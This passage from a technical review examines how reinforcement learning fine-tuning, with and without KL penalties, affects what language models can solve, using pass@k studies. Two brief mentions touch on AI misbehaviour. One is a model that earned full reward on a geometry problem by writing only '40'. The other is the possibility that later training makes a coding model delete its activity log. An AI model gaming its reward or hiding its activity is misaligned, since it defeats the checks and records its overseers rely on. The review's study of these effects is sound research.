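The blend loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, repeated rounds converge to the best policy under an ordinary penalty of weight αβ. For example, setting both α and β to 0.1 gives the same result as a fixed penalty of 0.01. The factors keep multiplying indefinitely only if α = 0, which is equivalent to a reset at every round.

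A weaker pull towards the base model may therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because He and colleagues also found higher reward at a given KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, changing β did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, use the base model to edit the policy's answers. In their programming experiments, the base model receives the problem, the policy's answer and the reward. It copies a correct answer unchanged and makes small corrections to a wrong one. If the corrected answer earns a higher reward than the original, they train the policy to imitate it.

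On four Python benchmarks, the average pass@1 was 25.2 per cent before training, 29.3 per cent after training with DAPO and 33.0 per cent with the editor added. The paper's headline gain of 30.8 per cent is over the untrained model, and the gain over DAPO alone is about 13 per cent.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of removing a KL penalty, because the two runs have different listed constraint weights and the editor adds worked corrections and 48 per cent more training time. In a separate comparison, the reward levelled off with a fixed KL penalty, collapsed without any constraint and kept rising with the editor. But Ma and colleagues had deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the fixed penalty began to collapse.

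The editor could help with discovery in a way that a smaller β cannot. A base model may be able to repair a nearly correct program that it would almost never write from the problem alone, and it could then learn from that success during training.

### Rare correct solutions that training loses

Training can also make a model lose correct solutions it could once produce. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) tracked individual correct solutions during standard GRPO training. The two least likely correct solutions to each problem became much less likely, and so did the correct solutions to problems that had only one or two.

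In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) model reasoning as a path through a branching diagram. An easy path uses only likely steps, and a hard path includes at least one rare step. The easy path works for most versions of a question, but some versions need a hard one. They prove that several standard algorithms without a KL penalty eventually make every hard path vanishingly rare, and that a strong enough penalty prevents this.

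They also ran a small simulation. A valid path is one that connects the question to the right end point.

| Method | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |
| Training that rejects easy questions | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |

Hard paths made up 27 per cent of the base model's valid paths, 26 per cent of the KL-penalised policy's and 6 per cent of PPO's. The penalised policy's share fits the formula for the optimum, which preserves the base model's ratios among equally rewarded responses. On a question that only a hard path can solve, the penalised policy is about three times as likely as PPO to take such a path. However, more than a third of the penalised policy's paths are invalid.

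Rejecting easy questions did slightly better in both respects, so a KL penalty is not the only way to protect rare solutions. The proof requires β to grow with the number of steps and branches, so a value such as 0.001 may give little protection. Bu and colleagues do not claim that their results apply directly to large models.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes applying the penalty only among responses that a checker marks correct. The policy can then drop wrong answers without penalty while keeping the base model's proportions among the correct ones. A new solution that was much rarer than a familiar one in the base model would therefore remain so after training.

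Shen and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the order in which a model trains on its own successful responses. They saved the responses that scored above average in reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty and used them to train fresh copies of the model. One copy was trained on the responses in their original order and another on the same responses shuffled. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, pass@64 was 51.9 per cent with the original order and 59.4 per cent with the shuffled order.

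Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training raised its pass@64 by 7.2 points. Doing the same in reinforcement learning itself reduced forgetting. Unlike a KL penalty to the base model, this mixing can also preserve a solution that the model first found during training.

### Which recipes keep the penalty

Several prominent recipes had dropped the KL penalty by 2026. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Ma and colleagues report that an earlier model in the series, Kimi K1.5, did use a KL penalty.

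*Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, also sets β to zero. Lambert, who worked on it, says that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The recipe's 9-billion-parameter model scored 33 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, well above the scores of larger models from earlier work.

Other code keeps a penalty, such as the open-source training library open-instruct, for which Lambert gives a fixed β of 0.05. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy at this setting can make an output at most about 485 million times as likely as it is under the reference model. Mittal and colleagues note that the ordinary KL penalty is of most interest for tasks without a checker, where a policy can exploit errors in the reward. Lambert links the penalty's smaller role to verifiable rewards, which are much less prone to overoptimization than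 reward models.

Developers who drop the penalty often restrain training in another way. In long tasks with many tool calls, the policy being updated can drift from the slightly older version that produced the samples. In the Tmax experiments, training was stable with fewer than five turns per task and grew less stable beyond ten. Newer methods therefore exclude tokens on which the two versions differ too much.

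A published β may be the weight on a penalty for diverging from the policy that produced the samples, rather than from the base model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO used such a penalty with β = 0.04 and collapsed under sparse rewards when the researchers removed it. This result does not show that training needs a penalty towards the base model.

### Why a policy stays close without a penalty

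Removing the KL penalty (β = 0) does not immediately move the policy far from the base model. Lambert shows a run without the penalty in which OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, trained on about a million sampled responses. The reward increased, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

Clipping slows the drift. A token's probability takes 72 rounds to rise from one in a million to one in two at an upper limit of 1.2, and about 54 at NVIDIA's limit of 1.28. The token also has to appear in the samples, so a run of a few hundred updates may end long before a rare behaviour becomes common. Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's restraint on each update made the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This slowing seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

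Training a model on its own samples also keeps it close to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. As its accuracy on the new task rose, its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised training on answers from outside the model reached similar accuracy only with a much larger loss of earlier ability.

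They then looked for the cause by comparing four training methods on the science questions, and found that the source of the samples mattered more than learning from mistakes. At the same accuracy, the two methods that used the model's own samples stayed closer to the base model than the two that used outside answers. In each pair, one method learned only from correct answers and the other also learned from wrong ones.

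Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. For a single prompt, this is Dymetman's filtered model, which keeps all the base model's correct solutions in their original proportions.

Shenfeld and colleagues' proof makes different assumptions from Bu and colleagues' proof that hard paths disappear without a penalty, which is why the two seem to contradict each other. Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as repeatedly selecting correct samples and fitting the policy to them, which preserves the proportions among those samples. Bu and colleagues follow individual gradient updates, which favour solutions that are already likely. Their hard paths are also correct for fewer versions of a question.

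An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning in practice does not reach the perfect policy closest to the starting network. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as the label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. The task was simple enough for them to calculate the closest perfect policy. Supervised training on that policy preserved more of the network's earlier ability than reinforcement learning did.

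The closest successful policy can still be far from the base model, at 13.8 nats for the one-in-a-million behaviour. With β = 0, no KL penalty keeps training from covering that distance once it has sampled the behaviour often enough.

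## Measurements of what trained models can solve that their base models could not

If a model solves more problems after reinforcement learning, it may have gained an ability, or it may only have become more reliable at what its base model could already do. Researchers try to find out by giving both models many attempts at each problem and comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

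1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and its benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each in 10 per cent of attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 per cent to 50. Training that added abilities would also put the trained model ahead at large k.

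| Success rate per attempt | Pass@256 | Pass@8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 0.8% |

In these studies, the base model "could not solve" a problem if it failed in all k attempts. The largest k in any of them was 16,384. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in that many attempts.

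### Base models that catch up

Much of the dispute goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Yue, Chen and colleagues compared four models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) to versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics using RLVR. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC.

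The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of the roughly 50 programming problems for which Yue and colleagues list results, one was solved only after training and four were solved only before it.

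They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, without a KL penalty. The table shows GRPO's results on 821 problems held out from training.

| Updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 improved mostly early in training, while most of the drop in pass@256 came late. Models trained with three of the six algorithms compared had a pass@256 slightly above the base model's, so reinforcement learning does not always reduce coverage immediately.

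Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a low value means the text's tokens are likely under the model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had perplexities under the base model that matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses.

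This evidence is weak because an average over tokens can hide a single decisive step. Suppose a thousand-token solution would have a perplexity of 1.20, except that it needs one token to which the base model assigns a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity only to about 1.22. The base model would almost never write the solution, yet the solution's perplexity would look ordinary.

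By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher pass@k than its base model across the range of k. Its training data contained solutions that it did not have to find by sampling.

### Answers kept, gained and lost

A benchmark average can stay the same while a model starts solving some problems and stops solving others. Wu and colleagues therefore recorded, for each problem, whether the base model and the trained model each found a correct answer when given the same number of attempts. They mostly allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 in other subjects. They allowed up to 16,384 only on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles whose results are not in the table.

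| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was produced by the prolonged training with reference resets described earlier, lost 175 and gained 48. Wu and colleagues conclude that current training mainly makes known solutions more reliable and rarely discovers new ones.

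The raw counts make the imbalance look larger than it is, because the base models had already solved most of the problems. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 5.7 per cent of the problems its base model had failed and lost 6.8 per cent of those its base model had solved. For OLMo-2-1B, both figures are about 12 per cent. OLMo-2-1B gained so many more problems partly because its base model had solved only 56 per cent of all the problems, which left more to gain. Its figures are also noisier because they come from fewer attempts, and a problem with a success rate near one in 256 can easily move in or out of the solved group by chance.

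Wu and colleagues give two explanations for the gains they found in Reasoning Gym. In some puzzles, such as colouring a graph, the base model could already produce the parts of a solution but rarely put them together correctly. In others, the base model had some of the ability but did not give its answer in the required format. The researchers had to rewrite parts of the grading code so that, for example, a correct palindrome with spaces between its letters would count.

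They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One was supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the answers in the dataset. The other was DAPO, which learns from the model's own attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the supervised model solved 101 benchmark problems that the base model did not, and failed 50 that the base model solved. The DAPO model gained 48 and lost 112. As with the model that learned from DeepSeek-R1, training on outside answers extended what the model could solve.

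A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost the ability to solve more problems as DAPO training went on. On a set of 675 olympiad problems, after 30 updates it could solve 13 that the base model could not, but could no longer solve 22 that the base model could. After 300 updates, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

Wu and colleagues also give a proof that training cannot raise a correct response's probability from below the detection limit to above it. They assume that training never samples such a response and that each token's score can change independently, which leaves out transfer between problems. Even under these assumptions, their bound allows the response's probability to grow by a factor of up to exp(2ηTK), where T is the number of tokens, K the number of updates and η the step size. With 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of 0.00001, that factor is about 485 million. They call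 any such factor negligible because the detection limit shrinks towards zero in the proof, but in the experiments the limit was a fixed number such as 0.00037.

### Gains that the total hides

Pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training makes this likely because most of its updates are on problems the model can already solve.

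In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with no KL penalty, making 20 passes through about 7,500 problems with eight attempts per problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5 per cent, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can't meaningfully raise its pass@256, but they can still make the model settle on one way of solving it, and they change parameters that the model uses for other problems.

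The share of training spent on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 per cent. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues tracked 265 benchmark problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of them within 256 attempts. After 20 epochs, it solved 38, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

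Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model's success rate stays the same and only one of 512 attempts succeeds, that success is equally likely to fall in the first 256 or the last 256. Of the 70 gains, 43 depended on a single correct answer. Only three had five or more. If training had changed nothing, five correct answers would all come from the trained model about 3 per cent of the time.

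About a quarter of the 265 problems were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints, so a single lucky sample is a less likely explanation for those. But a base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so later successes may only reflect an ability it already had. The overall loss is more certain, because chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and by the end there were four times as many losses.

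### Which updates do the damage

If updates on solved problems cause the losses, leaving out those updates should help. Chen and colleagues tested this by training only on problems where all eight current attempts failed. Standard GRPO produces no update from these attempts, because it compares rewards within each group of attempts and here they are all the same. Their version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and other answers, including any correct ones, more likely.

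The trained model's pass@256 was higher than the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks. But the base model may still be able to solve a problem that it failed eight times. If it solves a problem in 1.8 per cent of attempts, it has an 87 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row, even though its pass@256 on that problem is 99 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

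The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. The table compares its pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
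| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, the method prevented losses but added almost nothing to the base model's coverage. The gain on AIME 2025 was three problems out of 30.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves about 0.2 to 10 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer before training samples and reinforces it.

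In Zhou's remedy, the base model first attempts each problem eight times. If any attempt succeeds, training on that problem uses GRPO as usual. If none does, training ignores the reward and applies only a KL penalty. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and large-k coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

Chen and colleagues focus on the problems with no observed success, while Zhou stops rewarding answers to them. Both approaches can protect rare solutions. Making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for a rare correct one, and a KL penalty on the same problem keeps other updates from reducing that probability. Zhou acknowledges that the penalty preserves solutions but does not help the model discover new ones.

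### A few worked solutions

The largest gains come from a method that uses solutions written by a teacher model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the model being trained 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it solves rarely or never. The teacher writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The model trains on these solutions, then continues with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeat this cycle three times.

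In tests of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. But they left 350 cases unsolved in total, which implies that they failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

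This reverses the balance that Wu and colleagues found, but the difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The ordinary RLVR runs did not include the teacher's solutions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of those solutions from that of the curriculum. Even a few dozen examples can teach a general habit, such as checking a result halfway through, which the teacher's instructions specifically called for.

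Some of the base models' scores are also surprisingly low. A distilled reasoning model with 8 billion parameters solved only 15.2 per cent of MATH-500 on its first attempt, whereas an older one with 1.5 billion averaged 85 per cent when Wu and colleagues measured it. Short response limits or answer formats may explain the difference. If so, some of the "new" solutions reflect better presentation. The counts also do not fully match the benchmark scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply about 53 unsolved problems, but the count is 86.

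### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for new abilities in a model's internal activity. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to basic calculation and others to multi-step reasoning.

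Training on easy problems strengthened features for calculation and direct answers but weakened those for deliberate reasoning. Hard problems activated the reasoning features, but this helped only if the model sampled successful solutions. Medium-difficulty problems strengthened both kinds of features and improved benchmark scores the most.

These are changes in how strongly the model uses its features. The researchers applied the same autoencoder throughout training, so the measurements are comparable but cover only features that this autoencoder can represent. The results therefore fit the view that training adjusts existing abilities, but they do not rule out that it creates new ones.

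In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on one problem at a time. In their example of a hard problem, the model achieved a high reward only after moving much further from its starting point in KL divergence than it did on an easier one. Some successes on hard problems were spurious. On one geometry problem, the model earned full reward for writing only the number 40.

### Guesses, formats and memorised answers

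When a model gets many attempts at each problem (large k), it can often find the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time, and 8,192 almost always would. A score near 100 per cent on AIME after thousands of attempts per problem is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

Guessing may also favour base models over trained ones, because a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer has fewer chances to be right by accident. Wu and colleagues found that training made the final answers less varied. Over 32 attempts at a problem, Qwen2.5-32B's answers were on average as varied as a set of five equally common answers, and the equivalent number fell below two after training with DAPO.

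Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing explained the correct answers by reading responses to problems that the models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one response with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, the base model did so for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. Guessing does not explain the similar results in programming either, since a random program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

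Other researchers count an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. Wu and colleagues report that this stricter measure shows a stronger effect of RLVR on correct reasoning than ordinary pass@k. A trained model might therefore lose some answers that were correct by chance while gaining soundly reasoned ones, and pass@k would show only a loss.

Memorised answers could distort the comparison in the same direction. If a benchmark's problems and solutions were in the pretraining data, the base model might recall a solution once in a few hundred attempts, which would leave fewer problems that only the trained model could solve. Memorisation is less of a concern for the programming benchmark that Yue and colleagues used, because its problems were published between August 2024 and January 2025.

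The models in these studies are also small, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues caution that their results come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and may not hold at larger scales.

The finite number of attempts remains a problem even if every answer is sound. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from 23 to 99 per cent, so the problem will probably count as newly solved, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. This change requires a divergence from the base model of only about 0.04 nats on that problem.

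The same applies to tests for harmful behaviour. If a coding model never deletes its activity log in 256 test runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it deletes the log in less than about 1.2 per cent of runs, but later training could still make the behaviour common.

### Whether the penalty explains the losses

A KL penalty can't have caused losses in runs that did not use one. The table lists the runs by whether they did.

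| Run | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, 450 updates | None | Pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 20 epochs | None | 38 gained, 152 lost |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO | None | 48 gained, 112 lost |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | None | 26 gained, 86 lost |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and β = 0.001 | Yes | Much lower pass@128 than without the penalty |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Yes, with resets | 48 gained, 175 lost |
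| Qwen2.5-7B with Zhou's method | Only on problems with no success in eight base attempts | Better large-k coverage than GRPO |
| Curriculum with a teacher's solutions | Not stated | 226 gained, 38 lost |
| AceReason-Nemotron, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-2-1B | Not stated | More lost than gained in each |

Losses outnumbered gains by about 3.6 to 1 in ProRL-1.5B-v2, which used a divergence penalty, and by 3.3 to 1 in Skywork-OR1-7B, which did not. The models differ in many other ways, including their base models, so the similar ratios are weak evidence about the penalty's exact effect. But a model can clearly lose coverage without a penalty.

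The best policy under a KL penalty would not show such losses either. With a right-or-wrong reward, that policy multiplies the base model's probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is never less than 1. This reweighting therefore can't lower the total probability of correct answers, though Wu and colleagues suggest it can. Zhou also argues that it can't, and attributes the losses to training on small samples.

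The formula does not explain the scarcity of gains either. Even at β = 0.1, a fairly strong penalty, the optimal policy solves the one-in-a-million problem 2.2 per cent of the time. Its pass@256 on that problem would be over 99 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for the base model. If training reached this optimum, many problems that the base model had failed would count as gains. The limits on search better explain why so few did.

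A penalty can still affect which solutions survive training. In a direct comparison, Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. The AGPO runs described earlier showed almost no difference at that setting, and Shen and colleagues found that a penalty helped a model retain the ability to solve problems that its base could solve. At β = 0.001 the optimum allows enormous changes in probability, so these conflicting effects probably come from how training proceeds. Zhou's results suggest that the effect also depends on which problems the penalty applies to.

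AI systems proved major open results in 2026, so trained systems can produce new knowledge. No one could have predicted these proofs from pass@k on school and competition problems. But one cannot tell from a finished proof whether training used a KL penalty, or how much of the discovery came from search after training. Measuring what training added would require the training recipe and a test of the base model with the same tools and number of attempts.
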